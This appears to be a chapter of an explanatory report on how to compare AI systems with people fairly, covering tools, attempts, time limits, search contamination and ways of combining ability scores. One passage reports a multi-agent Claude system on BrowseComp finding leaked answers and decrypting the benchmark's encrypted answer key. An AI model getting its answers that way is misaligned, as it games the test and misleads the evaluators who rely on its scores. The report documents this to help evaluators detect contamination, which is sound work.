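An evaluator first has to decide whether to score a language model alone, a system built around it, or a person using that system. A model alone takes in text or pictures and produces an answer. A system is the model plus surrounding software, which developers call a harness, such as a search engine, a program for running code, and standing instructions. The same model can lead to very different scores in each case.

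Burnell and colleagues argue for scoring the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how their products work and the parts may be hard to separate. A score for the model alone would also be a poor measure of how the product performs in use. They add that the human brain has specialised parts too, which nobody tests separately before calling a person intelligent.

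They also see a drawback. If the score belongs to the system, the same model becomes "more intelligent" whenever someone builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the system can look the events up online, the test measures how well it searches instead of how well it remembers.

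*A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another. It gives two examples:

- **Search in place of recall.** A model that often misremembers facts can look them up. This hides its unreliable recall, and also its lack of any lasting memory of its own experiences.
- **A long context in place of long-term memory.** Many models can't retain what they learn from one conversation to the next, so users paste in everything relevant each time, such as a whole codebase. This works for short jobs, but it is expensive, and the paper argues that it won't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

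According to the paper, people may mistake such workarounds for real breadth. That is a good reason to test abilities without tools, but a customer who needs a correct date may not care whether it came from memory or a search. The difference matters to that customer when the workaround fails, for example because no database contains the fact or the project no longer fits in the context window. An evaluator who wants to predict those failures needs the score without the tool, even if the product always includes the tool.

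#### Doctors who use a model

A person using an AI system can do worse than the system alone. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) tested 101 American generalist physicians on cases that doctors had sent to specialists for advice. Each physician wrote treatment plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI.

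The physicians did better when they could use AI, but those with AI help still scored below leading models working alone. In cases where they used GPT-5.4, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it, and they often left out good suggestions it had made. If they had included those suggestions, the combined answers would have beaten both the physicians' own plans and the AI's.

Some physicians who had access to AI didn't use it. The gap between those who used AI and those who didn't was larger than the gap between the assigned conditions. But the physicians chose whether to use it, so those who did may have differed in other ways. Comparing the assigned conditions gives better evidence of what happens when a hospital provides the tool. Neither comparison gives a percentile for GPT-5.4 itself.

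Wu and colleagues found that a short instruction encouraging complete answers raised the scores of general-purpose models and lowered those of specialised clinical tools. An evaluator who gives a system such an instruction should also give it to the people it is compared with, who may otherwise leave things out because nobody told them how much detail to include.

### One system at four percentiles

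The choice of tools can matter a lot. Suppose researchers give a test of business research to two large groups of people. The first group works unaided and averages 40 points, while the second has search and a spreadsheet and averages 75. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15. A language model scores 30 without tools and 80 with the same tools as the second group.

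| | Against unaided people | Against people with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone (30 points) | z = −0.67, 25th percentile | z = −3.00, 0.1st percentile |
| Model with tools (80 points) | z = 2.67, 99.6th percentile | z = 0.33, 63rd percentile |

Someone selling the system could truthfully say that it beats 99.6% of people, and a critic that it loses to nearly everyone, because the seller's comparison gives tools only to the system and the critic's gives them only to the people.

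The matched comparisons place the model at the 25th percentile without tools and the 63rd with them. The first figure is useful to a researcher who wants to know what the model can do by itself, and the second to an employer choosing between the system and an equipped worker. The tools added 50 points to the model's score but only 35 to the people's average. The model's larger gain may itself reflect skill, since using a search tool requires knowing what to search for. It may also mean that the tools supplied most of the answers, and the evaluator would have to look at how the system reached them to find out.

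Without data from the second group, nobody could calculate the 63rd percentile. An evaluator can't estimate it by adding a fixed amount to the unaided scores to account for tools, because tools may also change how spread out the scores are.

### Microsoft's diagnosis system and the doctors without search

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested a Microsoft system called the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The people it was compared with had less help than they would have at work.

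Each case worked as follows:

1. The system or the doctor read two or three sentences about a patient.
2. They could then ask questions or order tests. A language model with access to the full case file supplied the results, and it made up plausible ones for tests that the published case didn't mention.
3. When ready, they committed to one diagnosis.
4. Another language model graded it from 1 to 5 against the published answer. A 4 or 5 counted as correct.

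MAI-DxO, for example, is a system built around one language model that plays five roles, including a doctor who keeps a list of likely diseases, one who argues against the leading theory and one who objects to wasteful tests. With OpenAI's o3, it diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at an average cost of $2,396 in tests and visits. A more expensive version, which ran several of these panels and chose among their diagnoses, got 85.5% right.

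The 21 doctors, all generalists with a median of 12 years' experience, averaged 19.9%, and the best got 41%. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources.

#### How fair the comparison was

The ban made sense because the published cases are online and a doctor could have searched for the answer. But it also kept doctors from using the guidelines and reference works they normally consult, and they couldn't ask a colleague or refer the patient. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) criticises the study for these restrictions, and adds that the cases were unusually hard and that the company tested its own product.

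Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They describe the doctors' results as a first approximation and write that it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master such a wide range of cases. They ask whether the right comparison is one doctor or a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists. Using a team would change both the people and the conditions, because part of a generalist's job in a hard case is deciding whom to refer it to.

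Other conditions were closer to equal, or favoured the doctors:

- **Cost.** The doctors spent an average of $2,963 per case, more than the cheaper version of MAI-DxO, so the system didn't win by ordering more tests.
- **Cases.** The doctors attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the main AI scores cover all 304. But the AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so the mismatch probably made the gap look smaller.
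- **Time.** The doctors had no time limit and took an average of 11.8 minutes per case. But the researchers also asked them to finish as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry.

For o3, the main benefit of the software around the model was lower cost. Without it, o3 got 78.6% of the cases right, only slightly less than the cheaper version of MAI-DxO, but cost $7,850 per case. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the software, so an evaluator can't assume that such software adds the same amount to every model.

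MAI-DxO beat all 21 doctors. If the doctors had been a random sample, this result would support a claim to about the 87th percentile of generalists working without references, by the formula for a system that beats everyone in the sample (0.05^(1/21) = 0.87). The result gives no percentile for doctors working as they normally do.

#### The comparison with references

A version of the study published in *Science* in October 2026 included doctors with reference materials. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), these were the results on the 304-case set:

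| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Doctors without references | 22% |
| Doctors with textbooks and online references | 36% |
| MAI-DxO | 83% |

References raised the doctors' score by 14 points, so the critics were right that the original conditions held doctors back, but this closed only about a quarter of the 61-point gap. MAI-DxO also led on a separate set of more typical emergency cases, scoring 80% to the doctors' 47%, so its lead isn't limited to rare puzzles.

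The newer comparison still used individual doctors rather than specialist teams. It also took place in a simulation, and EconoTimes notes that the results don't show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital to compare the system's assessments with those of doctors.

Test conditions can be unequal even when both sides get the same information about each case. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) compared nine clinicians with an AI system on 110 cases of rare disease. Both sides got the same patient records, but the clinicians had no references or tools, while the AI system included software that retrieves relevant medical knowledge. The study can support a comparison with unaided clinicians, but a hospital would want to know how clinicians would do with the same retrieval software.

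### A mathematics contest with Python

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) doesn't let its entrants use calculators. When OpenAI released its models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it reported their scores on the 2025 contest both with and without a Python interpreter, which lets a model write and run programs:

| | Without tools | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 88.9% | 98.4% |
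| o4-mini | 92.7% | 99.5% |

OpenAI warned that the scores with Python "should not be compared" with those of models without tools. It presented the Python scores as evidence of how well the models use tools, which is fair.

Python helps because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and some problems ask how many numbers or arrangements have a certain property. A program can often check every case, while an entrant has to find an argument that avoids doing so. The model still has to understand the problem and write a correct program, but the contest wasn't designed to test that skill.

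Even this small difference could change a rating. Relative to the human scores that Morris and colleagues give for this contest, o4-mini's z-score rises from 2.19 without tools to 2.48 with Python. On a normal curve, that moves it from about the 98.6th percentile to the 99.3rd, past the 99th-percentile threshold for Exceptional. The calculation is rough this close to a perfect score, and the higher percentile would also be misleading because none of the people had Python. The score with Python is still useful as a criterion-referenced score because it shows that o4-mini could solve nearly all the problems by writing code.

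### Attempts and selection in contest programming

In programming contests, a system's percentile can rise when it has more attempts or a better way to choose among its own answers. Entrants write programs to solve set problems, and a computer tests each program on hidden data. Codeforces, a popular contest site, rates entrants on their results against others, so a rating is easy to convert into a percentile of rated entrants.

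If a system solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.10, ten attempts give a 65% chance of success, and 50 attempts give more than 99%. Real gains are usually smaller, because there are some problems the system can't solve in any number of attempts. Suppose a system has a 20% chance per attempt on half the problems and no chance on the rest. It averages 10% with one attempt and about 45% with ten, but it can't exceed 50% however many attempts it gets.

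This formula assumes there is a way to identify the right answer among the attempts. In a contest, the hidden tests do this. A tax adviser who gets 50 draft returns from a system has no such test and would have to find the good one among them. The score after many attempts therefore matters most for tasks where answers are easy to check.

#### The same model under different rules

OpenAI measured these effects on o1-ioi, a 2024 model that it trained further for programming. It tested the model in simulated Codeforces contests and entered it in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where school students attempt six problems over ten hours.

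| Contest | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | No selection among samples | Rating 1807, 93rd percentile |
| Codeforces | Discards programs that fail the example tests in the problem | 2092, 96th percentile |
| Codeforces | Full selection method | 2214, 98th percentile |
| IOI | 50 submissions per problem, chosen at random | 156 points |
| IOI | 50 submissions per problem, chosen by the selection method | 213 points, 49th percentile |
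| IOI | 10,000 submissions per problem, no selection method | 362 points, enough for gold |

In the full selection method, o1-ioi wrote thousands of programs for each part of a problem. Other software then grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, ranked them and chose which to submit. On Codeforces, this method raised the same model from the 93rd percentile to the 98th.

The human entrants at the IOI could also make 50 submissions per problem, so the 49th-percentile result followed the contest's submission rule, while the gold-medal score did not. But an equal submission limit doesn't equalize the number of programs each side can write before choosing which to submit. A student can't write thousands of complete programs and submit the best 50.

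OpenAI's next model, o3, didn't need the elaborate selection method. An early version reached a Codeforces rating of 2724, the 99.8th percentile, and scored about 396 points on the same IOI problems with 50 submissions per problem. A newer model can therefore solve some problems without the extra attempts its predecessor needed.

#### What LiveCodeBench Pro found

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) tested models with one attempt and no tools. Medallists from programming olympiads helped create the benchmark and labelled each problem by the kind of thinking it requires. The best model at the time, o4-mini with high reasoning effort, solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Models were better at problems that depend on careful implementation than at those that need an unexpected observation.

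The benchmark put o4-mini's rating at 2116, while OpenAI had reported 2719 when the model could run its code in a terminal. Under the usual Elo formula, a player with a 603-point advantage should win about 97% of the time. The two tests also used different problems, so the difference in conditions may not explain the whole gap.

The team gave o4-mini at medium effort ten attempts per problem to see how much of the gap extra attempts could explain. Its rating rose from 1793 to 2334, but it still solved none of the hard problems. The team thought tools probably explained much of the remaining gap. A model that can run code can test its program on small cases and compare the results with those of a slow but reliable version, which helps it catch mistakes before it submits.

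The models that failed on hard problems were from the first half of 2025. In February 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rating of 2887 on LiveCodeBench Pro, and that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that uses more computing time, had a rating of 3455 on Codeforces. Only a handful of people have ratings that high. Models released later in 2026 may be stronger.

At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, an OpenAI entry solved all 12 problems within the same five hours as the students, and the best human team solved 11. The entry got 11 problems right on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth, so it hardly depended on repeated submissions. However, it combined several models, while each human team had three people sharing one computer. The result supports the claim that the system beat every team under the contest's rules, but it doesn't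 show how the two sides would compare with equal computing power.

### Time and computing

The time people are given can determine whether they outscore AI systems. Margondai and colleagues cite results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that both people and AI systems attempted. The best AI systems scored about four times as high as human experts with a budget of two hours, but the experts scored twice as high with 32 hours. People may need much of a short session to understand the task, and the AI systems of the time gained less than people did from a longer one.

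Those systems are old now, so current ones would probably stay ahead for longer. But the result still shows why a percentile from a two-hour test shouldn't be used to estimate performance on a week's work. An evaluator who has the resources should test at two or more time limits and report how the ranking changes.

Giving a model and a person the same number of hours doesn't equalize computing power, because a company can run a thousand copies of the model for an hour while an exam candidate works alone. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind needed days of computing to reach silver level, and experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language. In 2025 it reached gold level within the contest's time limit, working from problems in ordinary language. The later result is therefore stronger evidence for a human comparison than the seven extra points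 alone suggest.

Evaluators can compare such different resources by what they cost in money. Nori and colleagues estimate that running the models for MAI-DxO costs about 15 cents per case, compared with thousands of dollars for the patient's tests, so an evaluator can reasonably ignore the computing cost. If a system needed $5,000 of computing to do a job that costs $500 in wages, its percentile might be correct but would be a poor guide to its practical value.

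Speed can also be part of the ability being tested. Burnell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car has to recognise hazards quickly as well as correctly. For such tasks, evaluators should count a late answer as wrong for both the AI and the humans. For most written work, they can score quality under a shared deadline and report the time taken separately.

AI results also vary between runs under the same conditions, and Burnell and colleagues warn that they can differ wildly, especially on complex tasks. If a system scores 50, 60 and 85 on three runs of the same test, its usual performance is nearer the average of 65 than the best score of 85. An evaluator who ranks the 85 against the scores of people who took the test once gives the system two extra attempts.

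### When search finds the answers

Web access differs from other tools because the web may contain the test's answers. Developers often publish benchmark questions so that others can check them. A system that searches for a question's wording may then find a page with the answer, even if that page wasn't in its training data.

The effect on a score depends on how many answers the system can find and how much finding them helps:

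rise in score = share of questions with findable answers × rise in accuracy on those questions

Researchers at Scale AI measured this in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) by testing search-based AI agents on three public benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. On about 3% of the questions, the agents found copies of the benchmark with answers on Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked that site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the whole score would fall by less than half a point (0.03 × 15 = 0.45). The true effect could be larger, because the agents may still have had access to copies on other sites.

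Anthropic found a similarly small effect in March 2026, when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. A version with several agents working together reached answers in unintended ways on 11 of 1,266 questions. On nine, it found leaked answers, for example in research papers that quoted the questions. On the other two, it identified the benchmark, found the encrypted answer key and wrote code to decrypt it. Anthropic reran the 11 questions with the leaks blocked, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

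A quarter of a point won't change many ratings, but the two decrypted answers show that encryption alone may not protect a test from a capable system with web access. The share of findable answers could also be far larger on other tests. Every diagnosis in the *New England Journal of Medicine* set is already in print, so a doctor who would otherwise get 20% of the cases right could gain as much as 80 points by looking them up. Nori and colleagues therefore had much more reason to worry about search than one might think from the Scale AI and Anthropic figures.

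Instead of banning all search, an evaluator can block the pages that contain the answers and leave other references available, though copies may turn up elsewhere. Unpublished cases are safer. Wu and colleagues kept part of their medical benchmark private and deliberately trained a model on the public part. The model got nearly perfect scores on the public cases but not on the private ones, so comparing the two sets would expose this kind of memorisation. The same comparison works for search. If a system does much better on published questions than on equally hard unpublished ones, the evaluator should read its search history before calculating a percentile.

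### Which conditions to match

The tools an evaluator should allow depend on the claim being tested. If the claim is about an ability, neither the AI system nor the people it is compared with should have tools that do the tested work for them, but other tools are fine. A test of historical memory, for example, should exclude search but can allow a spelling checker. If the claim is about a job, both should have the tools they would have at work. A doctor could consult reference books and colleagues, and the AI system would have whatever the hospital plans to install with it.

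Evaluators can match conditions that have a human equivalent. When a condition has none, such as writing thousands of drafts in parallel, they should report its effect alongside the main result.

| Condition | Match for people and system | Report side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search, references, code and instructions | Scores with and without tools, for both |
| Attempts | Number of submissions, and any feedback between them | The system's score from one attempt and after selection |
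| Time | The deadline | Working time, computing cost and number of parallel copies |
| Published answers | Blocked pages or unpublished questions | Scores on published and unpublished questions |

If no people have taken the test under conditions like the system's, the evaluator should report the system's score without a percentile. Comparing people and a system under different conditions is justified only when someone could actually choose between them under those conditions. For example, if a remote clinic can offer patients either a nurse with no internet connection or an AI system running on a local computer, the evaluator can compare the two, as long as they report what each had available along with the rating.

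## Combining scores without hiding the gaps

An evaluator who tests a system on ten abilities gets ten scores, but readers usually want one. Every rule for combining them loses information. The loss is often small for people, because a person's scores tend to rise and fall together, but for machines it can be large enough that a system with no long-term memory looks nearly complete.

### What each rule gives a specialist

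Suppose three systems have scores from 0 to 100 on ten abilities, and 50 is a pass. The specialist scores 100 on one ability and 1 on each of the other nine. The gapped system scores 95 on each of nine abilities and 1 on the tenth. The all-rounder scores 60 on everything.

| Rule | Specialist | Gapped system | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 100 | 95 | 60 |
| Mean | 11 | 86 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 1.6 | 60 | 60 |
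| Harmonic mean | 1.1 | 9 | 60 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Abilities passed | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The three means and the minimum all come from one formula, the generalised mean:

combined score = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean, so ten points gained on one ability cancel ten lost on another. Low scores count for more as p falls. The formula approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the n scores multiplied together) as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity.

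Only the best-score rule ranks the specialist first, and people apply that rule without noticing when they shorten "Exceptional Narrow AI" to "Exceptional". The other rules rank the specialist last or joint last. Their scores vary far more for the gapped system, from 1 to 86. Today's general-purpose models look more like that system than like the specialist.

A specialist can still score well if the list includes several versions of its own task. If six of the ten abilities were branches of mathematics and a mathematics program scored 100 on all six, its mean would be 60 and it would pass "most" of the abilities, though its geometric mean would be 16. A stricter formula such as the geometric mean reduces the effect of a badly chosen list but doesn't eliminate it.

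Taking the minimum score is the hardest combining rule to game. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) bases a scale for autonomous AI on this rule. It sorts tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and a system reaches a level only if its worst result in every family clears that level's threshold.

The drawback of using the lowest score is that measurement error pulls it down. If a system's true score is 50 on all ten abilities and each measurement has a random error of 5 points, the lowest of the ten results will average about 42. Adding more tests lowers it further, although the system hasn't changed. The rating also depends heavily on how the evaluator tested the weakest ability. AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.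 If the puzzle result were the system's lowest score, the choice of software could move the rating by up to 37 points.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains that the right exponent depends on the work. Someone who forgets appointments can compensate with careful planning, but excellent spatial reasoning won't let a person drive if they have never learned the movements. The researchers use a weighted geometric mean by default. The weights come from 410 employees, who picked the five most important capabilities for each of their main activities and divided 100 points among them.

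Weights allow evaluators to rate a specialist system fairly for a narrow job, because a weakness doesn't lower its score if the job doesn't need that ability. But workers may leave out abilities that every adult has, such as remembering that an object still exists when it is out of sight, and a weakness in an ability with little weight barely lowers the score. Prunty and colleagues say their scores are meant for choosing which systems to try out, not for replacing a trial.

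### How many people pass a "most tasks" rule

The general column of the Levels of AGI table combines scores by counting tasks, and a Competent AGI has to reach the median on "most" of them. The share that counts as "most" matters more than it might seem, because it affects how many people would pass.

Suppose first that ten abilities are independent within a group of people. Each person then has a one-in-two chance of reaching the group's median on each ability, which gives 1,024 equally likely combinations of results. In 386 of them, the person reaches the median on at least six abilities, in 11 on at least nine, and in one on all ten.

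Real abilities aren't independent, and the average correlation between mental tests in people is close to 0.5. If every pair of abilities correlates at exactly 0.5 and the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the share of people who reach the median on all ten is 1/11. The proof takes four steps:

1. Give each person eleven independent random draws from the same normal curve: a baseline B, and one draw D for each of the ten abilities.
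2. Let the person's score on each ability be D − B. The shared baseline supplies half the variance of every score, so any two scores correlate at 0.5.
3. The median of D − B is 0, so the person reaches the median on an ability when its draw is at least as high as B. They reach it on all ten when B is the lowest of the eleven draws.
4. The eleven draws are alike, so each is equally likely to be the lowest. The chance that it is B is 1/11.

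A person is equally likely to reach the median on any number of the ten abilities, from none to all ten, because B is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the order. Each count therefore has a probability of 1/11, or 1/(n + 1) with n abilities.

| Abilities at or above the median | Share of people, independent abilities | Share of people, every pair correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
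| At least 6 | 37.7% | 45.5% |
| At least 8 | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| At least 9 | 1.1% | 18.2% |
| All 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |

Half of all people have an average score at or above the median, but only one in eleven scores at or above the median on all ten abilities. If "most" means nine abilities out of ten, more than four in five people would fall short of Competent. One person in ten reaches the 90th percentile, the "Expert" level, on any single ability, but at the same correlation only about one in 600 reaches it on all ten.

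Comparing the system with skilled adults makes the rule even harder to meet. The system has to match the median programmer at programming and the median translator at translation. If it earned even the Competent label in every area, it would have a range of skills that almost no individual has.

### The AGI Score

The AGI Score in *A Definition of AGI* is a mean, because each of its ten abilities counts for up to 10 points. These are the points behind the totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5:

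| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving it accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

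The maximum score for each ability limits how much a narrow system can score overall. A program that did all of mathematics perfectly and nothing else would get 10 points for mathematics and perhaps one more for fast arithmetic, however far it surpassed people. The impressive mathematical results of 2026 also add nothing to the total, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025. GPT-5 was 43 points short of the overall maximum, and 16 of those points were for long-term memory.

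The scheme protects less well against a single large gap. Its developers warn that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on storing new memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. They also acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable, and that different graders could reach different totals because much of the testing is manual.

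In August 2026, the project's website still listed AGI Scores only for GPT-4 (27) and GPT-5 (57). An evaluator who wants a score for a newer model has to run the tests and shouldn't extrapolate from those two.

#### Penalising imbalance

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a mean lets strong abilities pay for missing ones. Fourati's alternative calculates the generalised mean of the ten scores for every exponent from −1 to 1 and averages the results. A perfectly even system gets the same number at every exponent, so it loses nothing. An uneven one loses a great deal:

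| | Mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

(The 58% is one point above the total in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*.)

The argument for a penalty is sound where abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory. The exact numbers are much less secure, because GPT-5's scores include a zero. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, whatever the other scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, or floor. The choice of floor is arbitrary. No test could distinguish a floor of one millionth of full marks from a floor of one hundredth, since both mean that the model can't do the task. But the choice has a large effect. On GPT-5's current scores, the lower floor gives a geometric mean of 15% and the higher one gives 39%. The same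 change raises Fourati's overall score from about 23% to 36%.

The result also depends on how finely evaluators divide the abilities. *A Definition of AGI* treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as two abilities, on which GPT-5 gets 0% and 40%. Merging them into one ability at 20% would raise the geometric mean of the whole profile from 15% to 54%. Dividing an ability further lowers the score. When Fourati recalculates on-the-spot reasoning from its five parts, one of which is zero, GPT-5's score falls from 70% to 19% with the original weights and to 5% without them.

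Fourati supports the lower scores with results from other benchmarks. GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, because the share of puzzles a model solves doesn't measure its balance across ten abilities, and with so many benchmarks available, one can find a match for almost any percentage.

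The score is more useful for finding out which improvement would matter. Fourati simulates a version of GPT-5 whose memory storage rises from 0% to 30%. On the current scores, this would raise the mean by only three points, to 60%, but the geometric mean from 15% to 54%. Part of that jump comes from removing the zero, but being able to remember last week's work would probably make a model more useful than a three-point rise in the mean implies.

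### Cognitive profiles

An evaluator can avoid choosing an exponent by publishing the capability profile, which lists each ability separately. Burnell and colleagues propose profiles that give a percentile for each of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

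They describe three patterns. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties should do well in many real settings and matches "at least 50% of the human sample". A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone.

The middle description is easy to misread. A system exactly at the median on all ten faculties outperforms half of people on each faculty, but not the same half each time. If every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, the system beats one person in eleven on all ten and loses to another one in eleven on all ten. The remaining 82% are better at some faculties and worse at others. At the 99th percentile the description is fairly accurate, since only about 7% of people would beat the system on even one faculty.

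Nobody can yet fill in such a profile properly. In March 2026 Google launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties where Burnell and colleagues had found the largest evaluation gaps. An evaluator who averages only the faculties that have good tests assumes the system would do equally well on the rest. Leaving the rest blank is more honest and shows readers how much of the profile is missing.

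#### Six measured profiles

Prunty and colleagues have measured capability profiles for six real systems but did not compare them with humans. They had two language models rate the demands of about 19,500 benchmark questions, then combined the capabilities into eight groups based on which ones tended to occur together. They estimated each system's level in each group from the questions it got right.

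The six systems, from Google and OpenAI, had very similar profiles. They were strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, reasoning about actions and keeping track of objects. Levels varied more between abilities than between systems. The strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly in planning, where its estimated level was 4.25 and the next best system's was 2.37.

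Comparing two systems on one ability is safer than comparing one system's abilities with each other. The researchers don't assume that a demand level of 4 means the same thing for two different abilities, so whether a system looks better at facts than at planning depends partly on how they wrote the scales. The raw results show little of this contrast because nearly every question needed both abilities. On average, the systems correctly answered 59% of the questions that needed factual memory and 57% of those that needed reasoning about actions. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the two abilities. It recovered the right profiles for simulated systems, but those systems followed the model's own assumptions, and it isn't known whether real systems do.

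### The jaggedness index

To summarise how uneven a profile is, Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index. It has three steps:

1. Convert the system's score on each task to a z-score against people.
2. Replace any z-score above 3 with 3, and any below −3 with −3, so that one enormous superhuman result can't swamp the rest.
3. Take the standard deviation of the results.

An index of 0 means that the system is equally far above or below people on every task. The maximum is 3. With two tasks, the index is half the gap between them:

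| | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average z | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and less uneven, because it improved more on the puzzles. But the mathematics z-scores are measured against contest entrants, while the puzzle z-scores are measured against people in general. Against the general public, both models' mathematics scores would probably reach the limit of 3. The indices would then be 2.01 and 1.27, so both models would look more uneven, but the trend would stay the same. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) notes that the systematic study of jaggedness is still at an early stage.

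It is tempting to use the index as a measure of narrowness, but a pure specialist shows why that fails. Suppose a system has a z-score of 3 on one task and −3 on nine. Its average is −2.4. The one good result is 5.4 above that average and the nine bad ones are 0.6 below it, so:

index = √((5.4² + 9 × 0.6²) / 10) = √3.24 = 1.8

A system that scores 3 on five tasks and −3 on the other five gets the maximum index, 3.0. This is higher than the specialist's index, even though the system can do five times as many tasks. A system that scores 3 on nine tasks and −3 on one gets 1.8, the same as the specialist.

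Testing the specialist on more tasks makes its abilities look more even. With one success in 100 tasks, its index falls to 0.6 because its scores are almost uniformly low. If it then lost its only skill, the index would drop to 0, and someone tracking only the index would record an improvement.

Morris and colleagues present the index as a measure of spread, so these results are not errors in the formula. They also report the average z-score, which easily separates the cases: −2.4 for the specialist, 0 for the even split and 2.4 for the system with one gap. An evaluator who reports the index should always report the average too, and the lowest scores if there is room.

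### Measuring generality by difficulty

Both the index and Fourati's score depend on how someone has grouped the tasks. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, define generality without grouping tasks. They call a system general if it can solve all problems up to some level of difficulty, whatever the problems are about.

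Two imaginary test-takers both average 62.5% on six tasks. The first scores something on every task, and its results vary little from task to task. The second fails two tasks completely. The first looks more general, but sorting the questions by difficulty shows that it fails every question of one kind, including the easy ones. Its task scores hide this gap because each kind of question is spread across the tasks. The second solves the easy questions and fails the hard ones, as one would expect of a modest all-round ability.

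To turn this into numbers, they plot the share of problems a system solves at each difficulty h, and calculate:

- capability = the area under that curve
- M = the same area with each point multiplied by its difficulty h
- spread = √(2M − capability²)
- generality = 1 / spread

Two hypothetical systems attempt problems on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10. System A solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond. Its capability is 5, M is 12.5, and its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, so its generality is infinite. System B solves half the problems at every difficulty. Its capability is also 5, but M is 25, its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2. Someone who knew a problem's difficulty could predict whether A would solve it, but could only guess about B.

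The researchers tested 48 people and 12 computer programs on finding the missing letter in a series. They measured each series' difficulty by how much computation it takes to generate. Two programs built around regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series of the kind they were built for but failed easy ones that followed another pattern. This result is typical of a narrow system, and the researchers could detect it without sorting the series into kinds.

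However, simple learning programs were more general than people at about the same capability on a different test, in which both acted in a small artificial environment.

The raw measure has a weakness similar to the jaggedness index's. A specialist that solves 10% of the problems at every difficulty has a capability of 1, a spread of 3 and a generality of 0.33, which is higher than B's. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also give a normalised version, which runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 for both the specialist and B because neither does better on easy problems than on hard ones, and comparing their capabilities then shows which can do more.

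It is harder to find a scale of difficulty that works across different kinds of tasks. A letter series has a natural one, but it isn't obvious whether drawing a floor plan is harder than writing to a tax office. An evaluator could use the share of people who fail each task, which requires human data, or rated demands like those on the ADeLe scales, which depend on a rater's judgement. The measure also covers only the problems in the test, so a chess engine would look very general if they were all chess problems.

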